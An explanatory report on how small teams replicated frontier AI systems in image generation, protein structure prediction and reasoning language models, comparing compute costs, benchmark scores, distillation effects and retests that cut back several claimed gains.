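All the COCO scores below are for models that were not trained on COCO. The scores for DALL-E 2 and Stable Diffusion come from the 2023 paper on PixArt-α, a later model.

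| System | Date | FID on COCO (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| GLIDE (OpenAI) | December 2021 | 12.24 |
| Latent diffusion | April 2022 | 12.63 |
| DALL-E 2 (OpenAI) | April 2022 | 10.39 |
| Imagen (Google) | May 2022 | 7.27 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | October 2022 | 9.62 |

Measured by FID, an updated Stable Diffusion slightly surpassed DALL-E 2 after six months but did not reach Imagen. The small difference from DALL-E 2 means little because FID compares whole collections of pictures, so a model can score well while ignoring parts of the captions. Developers can also improve the score by tuning the guidance, though CompVis says it did not optimise Stable Diffusion for FID. The Decoder judged DALL-E 2 the better system at the time.

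The model card also lists weaknesses. Stable Diffusion could not write legible text, often drew faces badly and did poorly on requests such as a red cube on top of a blue sphere. It is fair to say that it came close to DALL-E 2 within months, but not that it matched the frontier in general.

The LAION-5B paper had warned that the dataset was suitable only for research. LAION withdrew the dataset in December 2023, after Stanford researchers found links to images of child sexual abuse in it, and published a cleaned version in August 2024. Anyone repeating the original training today would therefore have to use somewhat different data.

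### Cheaper repeats

MosaicML, a start-up that sold training software, showed that much of the cost was avoidable. In April 2023 it announced that it had trained its own version of Stable Diffusion 2 from scratch for less than $50,000. It saved time by running the image and text encoders once over the whole dataset and storing the results, instead of running them at every training step. In MosaicML's own tests, people rated its model's pictures about as good as the original's.

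PixArt-α, by researchers at Huawei and several universities, followed that autumn. Its FID was 7.32, close to Imagen's. Training took 753 days of computing on an A100, or about 18,000 hours, roughly an eighth of Stable Diffusion's 150,000. The researchers' price estimates, $28,400 for PixArt-α and $320,000 for Stable Diffusion, suggest an elevenfold saving, but they assume different hourly rates. Much of the reduction in computing came from better captions. A vision-language model wrote detailed descriptions to replace the web's often useless alt-text, and PixArt-α needed only 25 million pictures.

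In a 2024 paper on "micro-budget" training, researchers at Sony AI and the University of California, Riverside, trained a 1.16-billion-parameter model for $1,890, in about two and a half days on eight H100s. For most of the training, a small network first spread information across each compressed image, and then the main network processed only a quarter of it. The model's FID was 12.7, about the same as GLIDE's.

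These prices again cover only the last stage of a longer process. PixArt-α started from a network already trained to generate images of ImageNet's categories, and both models used ready-made text encoders and image compressors. About 15 million of the 37 million pictures in the micro-budget project came from other image generators, including Midjourney, a commercial service, so the project was partly distillation. Huawei and Sony are also large companies, although a university laboratory could afford to repeat their training runs.

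The best image generators have improved a lot since 2022, and GenEval scores show this better than FID. GenEval checks whether a picture contains the requested objects in the right number, colours and positions. PixArt-α scores 0.48 and DALL-E 2 scores 0.52, while Alibaba's researchers measured 0.84 for OpenAI's GPT Image 1 in 2025. They reported 0.87 for their own Qwen-Image, whose weights anyone can download, but Alibaba is one of the world's largest technology companies. OpenAI and Google both released stronger image generators late that year, so in 2026 the models that cost a few thousand dollars to train are probably further behind the best closed systems than Stable Diffusion was at its release.

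Stable Diffusion developers Rombach, Andreas Blattmann and Esser have moved on from small groups and founded Black Forest Labs, which released the FLUX image models in 2024 and raised $300 million in December 2025.

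## Protein structure prediction: academic versions of AlphaFold

Stable Diffusion's designers worked mostly at universities, but they needed a start-up's cluster and volunteers' data to train it. Biologists who wanted to match AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes, already had most of the data and needed much less computing.

A protein is a chain of amino acids, also called residues, that folds into a particular three-dimensional shape. The shape largely determines what the protein does and which drugs can attach to it. Laboratories can read a protein's sequence cheaply, but finding its shape by experiment takes months or years. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021) reports about 100,000 unique proteins with known structures and billions with known sequences. Structure prediction means using a protein's sequence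 to predict the positions of its atoms.

### Scoring a prediction

Researchers have tested their methods since 1994 in CASP, a contest held every two years. *AlphaFold 2 and NMR Spectroscopy* explains that entrants receive the sequences of proteins whose shapes other laboratories are still working out, and that independent assessors later compare the predictions with the experimental results.

Four measures of accuracy are common:

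- **RMSD** is the root-mean-square distance between matching atoms after a program lays the predicted structure over the true one. The unit is the ångström (Å), a ten-billionth of a metre, and lower is better.
- **GDT-TS** is the percentage of residues that lie close to their true positions, averaged over cut-offs of 1, 2, 4 and 8 Å.
- **TM-score** is (1/L) × Σ 1/(1 + (dᵢ/d₀)²), where *L* is the number of residues and *dᵢ* is the error in the position of residue *i*. The constant *d₀* grows with the protein's length and is about 4.6 Å for 150 residues. A residue in exactly the right place adds 1 to the sum, and one that is *d₀* away adds ½.
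- **lDDT** compares the distances between neighbouring atoms in the two structures, so it needs no overlay. A perfect score is 1.

At CASP14 in 2020, AlphaFold 2 predicted protein backbones with a median RMSD of 0.96 Å, compared with 2.8 Å for the next best method. Both figures exclude the worst-fitting 5% of residues. For scale, a carbon atom is about 1.4 Å wide.

### What AlphaFold 2 takes in and produces

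1. **Search.** Standard programs look for related proteins in public databases and line up their sequences in a table called a multiple sequence alignment. If two residues tend to change together over the course of evolution, they probably touch in the folded protein. The programs also look for known structures of similar proteins, called templates.
2. **Compare.** A neural network works on two tables, one for the alignment and one with an entry for every pair of residues. Its 48 blocks of layers repeatedly update each table from the other. Some updates consider three residues at a time, because if A is close to B and B is close to C, then A and C can't be far apart.
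3. **Build.** A second part of the network places all the residues at a single point, then moves and rotates each one into position.
4. **Repeat.** The program feeds the result back through the network to refine it.

AlphaFold 2 outputs the positions of all the atoms except hydrogen, and an estimate of how reliable each residue's position is.

### RoseTTAFold: working from a conference talk

DeepMind outlined AlphaFold 2 at the CASP14 conference in late 2020 but did not publish the full method until July 2021. David Baker's group at the University of Washington, which had come second in the CASP14 contest, tried to work out the rest.

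In *Accurate prediction of protein structures and interactions using a 3-track neural network*, Baek, DiMaio and colleagues (2021) list five things they knew about AlphaFold 2 from the conference. It started from the alignments instead of statistics calculated from them. It used attention, the main mechanism in transformers. It passed information back and forth between the sequences and a map of distances. It refined the atoms' positions directly, with a network that handles rotated structures consistently. DeepMind had trained the whole system together, from sequence to final positions.

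The group tried many combinations of these ideas. A network with two tracks, one for sequences and one for distances, did much better than the group's CASP14 entry. The best design added a third track for three-dimensional positions and let all three exchange information throughout. AlphaFold 2 turns to three-dimensional positions only after it has finished with the other two. The group's chips did not have enough memory to train on large proteins whole, so the group used pieces totalling 260 residues at a time.

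The RoseTTAFold paper came out on 15 July 2021, the same day as DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 paper. Epoch AI read the average TM-scores on the CASP14 proteins off a chart in the RoseTTAFold paper and got 80.3% for RoseTTAFold and 90.2% for AlphaFold 2. RoseTTAFold was clearly worse than AlphaFold 2 but better than every other CASP14 entry. It appeared seven months after the conference and about a year after DeepMind submitted its predictions.

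Baek and colleagues suggest that limited hardware, a different design or DeepMind's heavier use of computing for each prediction could explain the gap. The extra computing probably contributed little, since Jumper and colleagues later found that AlphaFold 2 was about as accurate without a step that had made it eight times slower.

A smaller training run is also a doubtful explanation. The group trained for four weeks on 64 V100s, which Epoch AI converts to 1.4 × 10²¹ FLOP, about half its estimate for AlphaFold 2. This conversion implies that a V100 peaks at about 30 trillion operations a second, but its specialised matrix units can reach 125 trillion. If the group used those units at the same fraction of their peak speed, its run took about 5.8 × 10²¹ FLOP, nearly twice the AlphaFold 2 estimate.

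### OpenFold: retraining from scratch

In July 2021 DeepMind released AlphaFold 2's weights and the code to run it. Biologists could use the program but could not retrain it for new tasks, because DeepMind had withheld the training code and the alignments. Recomputing the alignments would take millions of processor-hours.

*OpenFold* (Ahdritz, Bouatta and colleagues, 2024) describes how the team rebuilt both. Training the network from random weights took about 50,000 GPU-hours, or 47 days of continuous running on 44 A100s. At the Google price used above for GPT-NeoX-20B, that would cost about $150,000. The Flatiron Institute, the Texas Advanced Computing Center, Nvidia, Stability AI and a group called OpenBioML provided the computing. EleutherAI's Stella Biderman and Stability AI's Emad Mostaque are among the paper's authors.

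*OpenProteinSet*, a paper on the rebuilt training data, compares OpenFold with AlphaFold 2 on 90 protein domains from CASP15, the 2022 contest. OpenFold averaged 73.8 on GDT-TS and AlphaFold 2 averaged 74.6, a difference of about 1%. OpenFold did at least as well on 45 of the domains. The designs are so similar that each program can run the other's weights. OpenFold is close enough in both accuracy and design to meet Cottier's definition of a replication. The team first reported the result in November 2022, 16 months after DeepMind's paper and more than two years after CASP14.

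However, OpenFold had two advantages. Its training data included experimental structures published up to December 2021, while AlphaFold 2's stopped at April 2018. In addition, about three-quarters of its training examples were structures that AlphaFold 2 had predicted. DeepMind had used the same proportion of predicted structures but had trained its own initial model to make them. The OpenFold team could not afford to do this, so its replication was partly distillation.

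The team also ran into problems it had not expected from reading the AlphaFold 2 paper. One description of how to filter the data was ambiguous, and the team ended up with 270,262 alignments, compared with DeepMind's 355,993. Some training runs stalled for thousands of steps at an lDDT of 0.30 to 0.35, when others had reached 0.83. The cause seemed to be that the training program capped the measured error for whole batches of proteins at once. The stalls stopped when the team applied the cap to each protein separately. A bug also hid the templates for most of the training examples during the longest phase of training. The team found the bug too late and did not have the resources to repeat the run.

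### AlphaFold 3 and its followers

On 8 May 2024, Google DeepMind and its sister company Isomorphic Labs presented AlphaFold 3. Abramson, Adler and colleagues (2024) report in *Accurate structure prediction of biomolecular interactions with AlphaFold 3* that it can predict how proteins fit together with DNA, RNA, drug-like molecules and ions. The model places atoms by diffusion, starting from random positions much as Stable Diffusion starts from random noise.

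At first, DeepMind published no code and offered only a web service with limits on its use. That November it released the code and gave academics the weights on request for non-commercial work.

Baker's laboratory developed a program with similar aims, RoseTTAFold All-Atom, at about the same time. On PoseBusters, a set of 428 proteins with small molecules attached, a prediction succeeds if it places the molecule less than 2 Å from its true position. *Beyond rigid docking*, a review of such programs, gives RoseTTAFold All-Atom a success rate of 42%. Abramson and colleagues found AlphaFold 3 far more accurate on the same test.

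The closest academic follower was Boltz-1, which researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) released in November 2024, six months after the AlphaFold 3 paper. Employees of two drug-discovery companies, Genesis Therapeutics and CHARM Therapeutics, were co-authors. In *Boltz-1 Democratizing Biomolecular Interaction Modeling*, Wohlwend, Corso and colleagues (2025) explain that they first reproduced AlphaFold 3 from its published description and then changed parts of it. They trained on about 8.7 million examples, compared with AlphaFold 3's 38 million, and estimate that they used about a quarter of the computing time. About two-fifths of their examples came from OpenFold's collection of structures predicted by AlphaFold 2.

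Wohlwend and colleagues compared Boltz-1 with AlphaFold 3 and Chai-1 on 541 recent structures and 66 from CASP15. AlphaFold 3's average lDDT was slightly higher, probably because it was better with RNA and DNA. The differences in how accurately the models predicted proteins binding to one another or to small molecules were within the margin of error.

All three programs often produced physically impossible results, such as overlapping atoms. AlphaFold 3's top-ranked predictions passed every physical check for 58% of the structures, Boltz-1's for 43% and Chai-1's for 27%. The MIT team then added a correction to Boltz-1 that pushes atoms towards plausible positions as the program removes noise. This raised its figure to 97%, above AlphaFold 3's, with little change in accuracy.

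Companies built other versions. The start-up Chai Discovery released Chai-1 in autumn 2024 without its training code. ByteDance, which owns TikTok and is too wealthy to count as a small group, built Protenix. The OpenFold consortium, whose members include companies and universities, released a preview of OpenFold3 in October 2025 and was still working to match AlphaFold 3's accuracy.

In June 2025 the MIT group and the drug company Recursion released Boltz-2. The paper *Boltz-2* reports that the model predicts structures better than Boltz-1 and can now also predict how tightly a small molecule binds to a protein, which helps chemists judge whether a drug will be potent enough.

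Outside researchers still find AlphaFold 3 more accurate than the academic versions. *Analysing open-source protein folding models for nanobody binding prediction* describes Boltz-2 as slightly less accurate. The gap is wider for antibodies, the proteins the immune system uses to recognise invaders. The review *AI-driven drug reposition for pathogens* cites the FoldBench benchmark, on which AlphaFold 3 correctly predicted how an antibody attaches to its target in 47.9% of cases, well ahead of the other programs.

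The MIT comparison could easily have missed such a gap because it averaged over many kinds of molecule and allowed each program five predictions per structure. For their antibody results, Abramson and colleagues ran AlphaFold 3 from 1,000 random starting points and took the prediction it rated highest. Boltz-1 therefore matched AlphaFold 3 in ordinary use, but not on every kind of problem.

### Why proteins were easier than GPT-3

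The most obvious difference is the size of the training run.

| Model | Parameters | Training compute (FLOP) | Share of GPT-3's compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold 2 | 93 million | 3 × 10²¹ | 1% |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | 20 billion | 5.7 × 10²² | 18% |
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 3.15 × 10²³ | 100% |

DeepMind trained AlphaFold 2 on 128 TPU cores for about 11 days per run. It needed six runs, one for the model that predicted the extra training structures and five for the final versions. Together, they would have taken only about 6% of GPT-3's compute, or a third of GPT-NeoX-20B's.

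Counting operations somewhat exaggerates the difference between training GPT-3 and AlphaFold 2, because AlphaFold 2 is hard to run efficiently. It has few parameters, but it produces enormous intermediate results for all the pairs of residues, and the memory it needs in training grows with the cube of the protein's length. If OpenFold took as much arithmetic as AlphaFold 2, each of its chips averaged about 17 trillion operations a second, compared with 117 trillion for EleutherAI's. At EleutherAI's speed, GPT-3 would have taken about 750,000 A100-hours, 15 times as many as OpenFold took.

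The data was also public. *Starting at Go* (Rothman, 2023) points out that AlphaFold built on decades of experimental work on protein structures. Biologists had deposited their results in the Protein Data Bank, which anyone can download, whereas EleutherAI had to build its own dataset, the Pile, before training its models.

AlphaFold 2's design also needs relatively few known structures for training. Ahdritz and colleagues retrained OpenFold on only 1,000 protein chains, less than 1% of the usual number, and it reached an lDDT accuracy score of 0.64. The first AlphaFold, the best program of 2018, had a median score of 0.62 after training on over 100,000. With the full data, OpenFold reached about 90% of its final accuracy in 1,500 GPU-hours, 3% of the whole run, so a university group could try many variations. These short runs missed rarer structural features, and the alignments supplied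 much information about shape even when known structures were scarce. But the results suggest that most of AlphaFold 2's advantage came from its design, which others could copy once DeepMind had described it.

The CASP contest gave every team the same target. Developers also have less room to influence a score based on a protein's measured shape than they have with tests of language models. Between contests, a service called CAMEO tests programs on newly determined structures, and RoseTTAFold outperformed all the other programs tested there in May and June 2021.

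Finally, the teams that followed DeepMind were already experts, whereas most of EleutherAI's early members came from outside their field. Baker's group had built the second-best program, behind AlphaFold 2, and Baker later shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry with DeepMind's Demis Hassabis and John Jumper.

Yet Baker's group had all these advantages in early 2021, and RoseTTAFold still fell ten points short. The OpenFold team closed the gap with a similar number of GPU-hours, though on newer chips. It also had DeepMind's full description of the method, and it used AlphaFold 2's weights to make most of its training examples. If DeepMind had not published both, academics might have taken much longer to catch up.

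## Reasoning models built on other developers' models

The OpenFold team trained mostly on structures that AlphaFold 2 had predicted, but it started from random weights. Since 2023, small groups working on language models have usually taken a bigger shortcut by downloading a model that a large company has pretrained and training it a little more, often on text that a stronger model generated.

### Imitating ChatGPT

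In February 2023 Meta gave researchers access to LLaMA, a family of base models with 7 to 65 billion parameters. A month later, researchers at Stanford University released Alpaca. They had generated 52,000 instructions and answers with OpenAI's text-davinci-003, a close relative of ChatGPT, for less than $500, and trained the smallest LLaMA on them for under $100. At the end of March, four months after ChatGPT came out, a group based mainly at American universities released Vicuna, a 13-billion-parameter LLaMA trained for about $300 on some 70,000 ChatGPT conversations that users had shared online. Using GPT-4 as the grader, its developers reported that Vicuna reached over 90% of ChatGPT's quality.

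That figure was too high. *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023) reports that imitation improved a model's style and its ability to follow instructions, but that the model still fell short on factual accuracy, coding and problem solving, and that paid human raters had trouble noticing these weaknesses. It concludes that a company can protect its lead by pretraining a powerful base model, but that a group with an equally good base model can copy the company's product cheaply. By late 2024 anyone could download base models far better than LLaMA.

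### What o1 added

OpenAI released o1-preview on 12 September 2024, giving teams that replicate frontier results a new target. The model writes a long chain of reasoning before it answers, in which it can try an approach, find a mistake and start again. OpenAI trained it by reinforcement learning and reported that its accuracy rose with more of this training and with more computation spent on each question. Researchers call the second effect test-time scaling.

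The AIME, an American mathematics contest for strong secondary-school students, became the usual benchmark. Each year's contest has 30 problems with whole-number answers from 0 to 999. On the 2024 problems, o1-preview scored 44.6% and the full o1, released in December 2024, scored 74.4%. GPT-4o, OpenAI's best earlier model, scored about 12%.

OpenAI hid o1's reasoning and kept its method secret. But Alibaba's QwQ-32B-preview, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking and DeepSeek-R1 soon produced reasoning anyone could read. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek used about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train R1, and guesses that OpenAI used ten times as much for o1.

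Small groups then had two ways to build a reasoning model. They could distil one of these models by training another model on its written reasoning, called traces. Or they could use reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, where a program gives each attempt a reward of 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong.

Many groups that chose reinforcement learning used Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a method that DeepSeek had published in 2024. The model attempts each problem several times, and GRPO calculates an "advantage" for each attempt *i* from its reward *r*:

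Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of all r) / (standard deviation of all r)

If two of eight attempts are right, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433, so each right attempt has an advantage of (1 − 0.25) / 0.433 = 1.73 and each wrong one has −0.58. Training makes the tokens in the right attempts more likely and those in the wrong attempts less likely. If all eight attempts are wrong, every advantage is zero and the problem contributes nothing to training. GRPO compares the attempts with one another, so it doesn't need the second network that PPO, an older method, uses to estimate how good an attempt is.

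GRPO also limits how far one update can go. In the formula that *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) sets out, each token contributes

min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A)

where *ρ* is the token's new probability divided by its old one. With ε = 0.2, the program gains nothing by raising a token's probability to more than 1.2 times its old value.

### Five inexpensive projects

Between January and March 2025 several groups announced low-cost reasoning models. All five in this table built on Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models.

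| Project | Starting model | Training data | Hardware time | Stated cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sky-T1 | Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 17,000 examples, with reasoning from QwQ | 152 H100-hours | $450 |
| s1 | Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 1,000 traces from Gemini | 7 H100-hours | none |
| TinyZero | Qwen2.5-3B | its own attempts at a number puzzle | not stated | under $30 |
| DeepScaleR | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, already trained on R1's outputs | its own attempts at 40,000 problems | 3,800 A100-hours | $4,500 |
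| Open-R1 | a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model | traces from R1 | about 55,000 H100-hours to produce the traces | none |

The scores of the three that invite comparison with o1-preview are as follows. GPQA Diamond is a set of 198 difficult science questions.

| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 74.4% | 94.8% | 77.3% |
| o1-preview | 44.6% | 85.5% | 73.3% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 26.7% | 84.0% | 49.0% |
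| Sky-T1 | 43.3% | 82.4% | 56.8% |
| s1 | 56.7% | 93.0% | 59.6% |
| DeepScaleR | 43.1% | 87.8% | – |

NovaSky, a team at the University of California, Berkeley, released Sky-T1 four months after o1-preview. Lambda Labs and Anyscale provided the computing, according to NovaSky's *Sky-T1* (2025). Sky-T1 scored 43.3% on the AIME, which is above the 40.0% that NovaSky's *Sky T1 32B Preview* reports for o1-preview but below OpenAI's own figure of 44.6%. The difference between 43.3% and 40.0% hardly matters, because it amounts to solving 13 problems out of 30 instead of 12.

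In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) started with 59,029 questions and had Gemini write a reasoning trace for each. They discarded badly formatted questions and any that either of two Qwen models could already solve. From the remaining 24,496, they picked 1,000 across 50 subjects, favouring long traces. The model trained on these scored 50.0% on the AIME, compared with 36.7% when trained on 1,000 examples chosen at random. Training on all 59,000 gave 53.3%, which was not a clear improvement. Only about 54% of the selected solutions were correct, which the group accepted because it wanted the model to learn how to reason. A later version, s1.1, used traces from DeepSeek-R1, according to *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026).

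The group also found a simple way to make the model think longer. When the model tries to end its reasoning, the program blocks the ending and adds the word "Wait", which often leads the model to recheck its work. This raised s1's AIME score from 50.0% to 56.7%, or from 15 correct answers to 17. Blocking the ending more than about six times brought no further gain, and doing so too often could send the model into repetitive loops.

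The paper's claim that s1 beats o1-preview by up to 27% describes a relative difference in scores. On AIME, s1 scores 12 percentage points higher, a difference of between three and four problems. That score is the best of several that the researchers obtained on the same test with different amounts of thinking. On GPQA Diamond, s1 scores almost 14 points lower than o1-preview.

TinyZero, another Berkeley project, took on a much narrower task. Jiayi Pan and his colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a small model to solve Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. The model learned to try combinations and check them, as DeepSeek had reported for its own experiments. The project reproduced this effect of the training method without producing a general rival to o1 or R1.

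For DeepScaleR, Luo, Tan and colleagues continued training the smallest of DeepSeek's distilled models. They calculated that copying DeepSeek's reinforcement learning directly would take at least 70,000 A100-hours even for a model this small, because generating long answers takes a lot of compute. They saved most of that time by allowing only short answers at first. The first stage used eight A100s and the later ones used 32, according to *DeepScaleR 1.5B Preview*. The stated cost works out to $1.18 per A100-hour. At the Google price of $2.93 used above for GPT-NeoX-20B, the same run would have cost about $11,000. Agentica's *DeepScaleR* (2025) claims a lead over o1-preview on the AIME using a score of 40.0% for o1-preview, but the lead disappears if OpenAI's figure for o1-preview is used instead.

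Hugging Face started Open-R1 in January 2025 to rebuild the training data and code that DeepSeek had not released with R1. The project generated about 800,000 reasoning traces by running R1 on 512 H100s for four to five days. That is more than 300 times the GPU time of Sky-T1's training run, and only a company with its own cluster could easily supply it. But once Hugging Face had published the traces, other groups could train on them without generating their own.

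### Seven hours added to millions

The seven hours that Muennighoff and colleagues spent on training s1 look very different next to the pretraining of the model they started from. Alibaba reports that it trained the Qwen2.5 models on up to 18 trillion tokens, and the 32-billion-parameter version has about 32.5 billion parameters. By the rule of six operations per parameter per token, its pretraining took

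6 × 32.5 × 10⁹ × 18 × 10¹² ≈ 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP

or about 11 times as much as GPT-3's.

The training that turned Qwen into s1 ran on 16 H100s for 26 minutes. An H100 can perform at most about 9.9 × 10¹⁴ operations a second at the precision usual for training, so the run used no more than 2.5 × 10¹⁹ operations. That is at most 1/140,000 of the compute Alibaba had used to pretrain Qwen.

Repeating the pretraining would take about 2.5 million chip-hours on H100s running at 40% of their top speed. At $3 per chip-hour, this would cost $7.4 million, while the fine-tuning would cost about $21.

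The final training run was only part of the work behind s1. Alibaba had already trained the Qwen model to follow instructions, Google's Gemini generated the reasoning traces, and the researchers used Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet to grade the Qwen models' answers and sort the questions by subject. The team also trained a comparison model on all 59,000 examples, which took 394 H100-hours, 56 times as many as s1 itself.

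Muennighoff and colleagues suppose that the model had seen a great deal of reasoning during pretraining and that their thousand examples activated an existing ability. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) takes the same view of s1. If this is right, s1's low cost depended on Alibaba having released a model that already had most of the reasoning ability s1 needed.

### How much distillation transfers

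DeepSeek's own distilled models are the clearest test of what training on a stronger model's outputs can achieve. The company trained several smaller models on 800,000 examples prepared largely with R1. Epoch AI estimates that the examples contained about 4 billion tokens. It also collected the following scores.

| Model | Active parameters | AIME 2024 | MATH | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
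| DeepSeek-R1 | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The 32-billion-parameter model is the same size as s1 but was trained on 800 times as many examples. It scores 16 points higher on the AIME but only 2.5 points higher on GPQA Diamond. Training on traces seems to improve mathematical reasoning much more than knowledge of science, which fits the earlier finding about imitations of ChatGPT.

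Epoch AI tentatively estimates from such cases that distillation can make training several times more efficient. The gain appears to be a factor of hundreds or more on MATH alone, but it is smaller when a model has to keep most of its teacher's abilities across many subjects. For example, the open model Olmo 3 outperformed the best open models of its size with one-sixth as many training tokens. Its developers made other improvements besides distillation, so Epoch AI treats a factor of six as an upper limit on distillation's contribution. In another broad comparison, human voters preferred OpenAI's GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only about 56% of the time, although GPT-5-mini probably has several times fewer parameters.

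Epoch AI doubts that a model a hundred times smaller than its teacher could keep the same range of abilities. Distilled models may also do unusually well on the tests their developers had in mind. Reasoning in a wide range of settings usually takes large-scale reinforcement learning, so a model trained only on a teacher's outputs will probably lack part of what the teacher learned.

Epoch AI says the Qwen models were trained on R1's full probabilities for every possible next token, which few outsiders can obtain for a commercial model. Muennighoff and colleagues instead describe ordinary training on 800,000 written examples. If they are right, a small group could use the same method with any model that shows its reasoning.

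### Stronger models for narrower tasks

Later in 2025 several teams matched systems much better than o1-preview on particular tests. In April the DeepScaleR team and the company Together AI released DeepCoder-14B, which they had trained by reinforcement learning for two and a half weeks on 32 H100s. It solved 60.6% of the programming problems in LiveCodeBench. OpenAI's o3-mini, released just over two months earlier, solved 60.9% at its lowest thinking setting. DeepCoder began as DeepSeek's 14-billion-parameter distilled model, which DeepSeek had made from an Alibaba model.

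In November the Chinese social-media company Weibo released VibeThinker-1.5B, which it built by further training a Qwen model. Weibo said this further training cost $7,800. VibeThinker-1.5B scored 80.3% on the 2024 AIME, slightly above R1, but about 47% on GPQA Diamond, nearly 25 points below R1. Weibo is too large to count as a small group, but a university laboratory could afford the same training.

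Nous Research, which had trained Consilience over the internet, went further in mathematics that December. Its Nomos 1, a modified Qwen3 model with about 3 billion active parameters, scored 87 out of 120 on that year's Putnam, a notoriously hard contest for undergraduates. That score would have placed second. The original Qwen3 model scored 24 when run in the same way. Part of the performance came from a program that had the model produce and compare many solutions, so the score reflects both the model and the program. The result shows how much a small company could improve a free model in one field, several months after OpenAI and Google had reported gold-medal scores on the International Mathematical Olympiad.

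### Scores that did not hold up

In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) retested many of these cheap models under a single set of conditions. They ran each model on the AIME ten times, because a model that samples its words at random gives different answers on each run. A model's score could differ by 5 to 15 percentage points from one run to another. Moving a model to a different computer cluster changed its average by up to 8 points.

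Most of the gains from further reinforcement learning on distilled models disappeared. The most striking case was Open-RS, whose developers trained three small models on four A40 graphics processors in under 24 hours. Their paper, *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Small LLMs*, claims a score of 46.7% on the 2024 AIME, higher than o1-preview's.

| Model | Claimed, AIME 2024 | Retested, AIME 2024 | Retested, AIME 2025 |
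|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, the common starting model | 28.9% | 28.7% | 22.3% |
| Open-RS, three versions | up to 46.7% | 28.9–31.3% | 21.3–24.7% |
| DeepScaleR | 43.1% | 37.0% | 30.3% |

Hochlehnert and colleagues found that, of the improvements on this starting model, only DeepScaleR's was robust across tests. It gained about 8 points on the AIME in both years. The 2025 contest took place months after Alibaba released Qwen2.5, so the starting model could not have memorised its problems. But DeepScaleR's AIME score of 37.0% is below even the lower of the two published figures for o1-preview.

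Models trained on traces held up better in the retests. A 7-billion-parameter version of s1.1 scored 21.0% on the 2025 AIME, compared with 7.3% for the Qwen model it came from. Open-R1 scored 35.5%, and OpenThinker2, which an open collaboration of universities and companies had trained on published data, scored 41.0%, slightly above the 39.0% of DeepSeek's own distilled model of that size. A public project had thus repeated DeepSeek's distillation within a few months. However, OpenThinker2 did worse than its predecessor on three other mathematics tests, so Hochlehnert and colleagues suspected that its developers had fitted the data too closely to the tests they reported.

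### Gains from random rewards

Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) raised doubts about the Qwen models themselves in *Spurious Rewards*. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B by GRPO with random rewards, and its score on MATH-500 still rose by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 when they rewarded correct answers.

Random rewards contain no information about which answers are right, so the improvement must have come from something the model could already do. Shao and colleagues trace it to GRPO's clipping, which limits how much an update can change a token's probability. With ε = 0.2, a token with a probability of 0.9 has an upper limit of 1.08, which no probability can reach, so the limit never restrains its rise. A token with a probability of 0.01 can rise only to 0.012. Over many random updates, the model's common habits therefore become more frequent and its rare ones less so. Qwen often reasons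 by writing computer code without running it, which helps with mathematics, and random rewards increased the frequency of this habit from 65% to over 90%.

Misleading rewards often failed to help other families of models, such as Llama 3 and OLMo 2. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) reports that they helped a Llama model on only two types of task.

Others suspect contamination, the presence of test problems in a model's training data. *Reasoning or Memorization?* blames it for Qwen's results, and *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) similarly concludes that the training activates memorised answers. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) complicates this account. It reports experiments with training problems from datasets that are not among Qwen2.5-Math's listed sources, and argues that random rewards mainly make the model's choices less varied.

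Chandak, Goel and Prabhu suggest that part of the gains reflects poor testing of the starting models. They examined seven popular papers on reinforcement learning, including *Spurious Rewards*, and found that most reported much lower scores for the starting model than Alibaba or independent testers had obtained. In several cases, the trained model did worse than its starting model under proper testing. A model can gain many points by learning to put its answer in the format the grading program requires, and a better prompt can achieve the same gain without training.

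These explanations can all be partly true, and under any of them a large gain on MATH-500 is weak evidence that a small group has improved a Qwen model's reasoning. A gain is much more convincing if it appears on tests written after the model's release, holds across repeated runs, and is measured against a properly tested starting model. DeepScaleR's smaller gain met all three conditions.

### New ability or better odds

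Even a real gain might only make a model more reliable at problems it could already solve sometimes. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) investigated this in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* using pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in *k* attempts. A model with a 2% chance of solving a problem on each attempt will usually fail the first time, but it has a 92% chance (1 − 0.98¹²⁸) of solving it at least once in 128 attempts.

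Models trained by reinforcement learning solved more problems than their base models when *k*, the number of attempts at each problem, was small. As *k* rose into the tens or hundreds, the base models overtook them on every mathematics test. On Minerva, a set of science and mathematics problems, a 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9 percentage points at 128 attempts. Lucky guesses do not seem to explain this, because Yue and colleagues read the base model's reasoning on 25 of the hardest school-level problems it had solved and found at least one valid solution for 24 of them.

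One study concludes that reinforcement learning of this kind made good solutions more frequent but added no new ones and lost some rare ones. Distillation, by contrast, could give a model new ways of reasoning.

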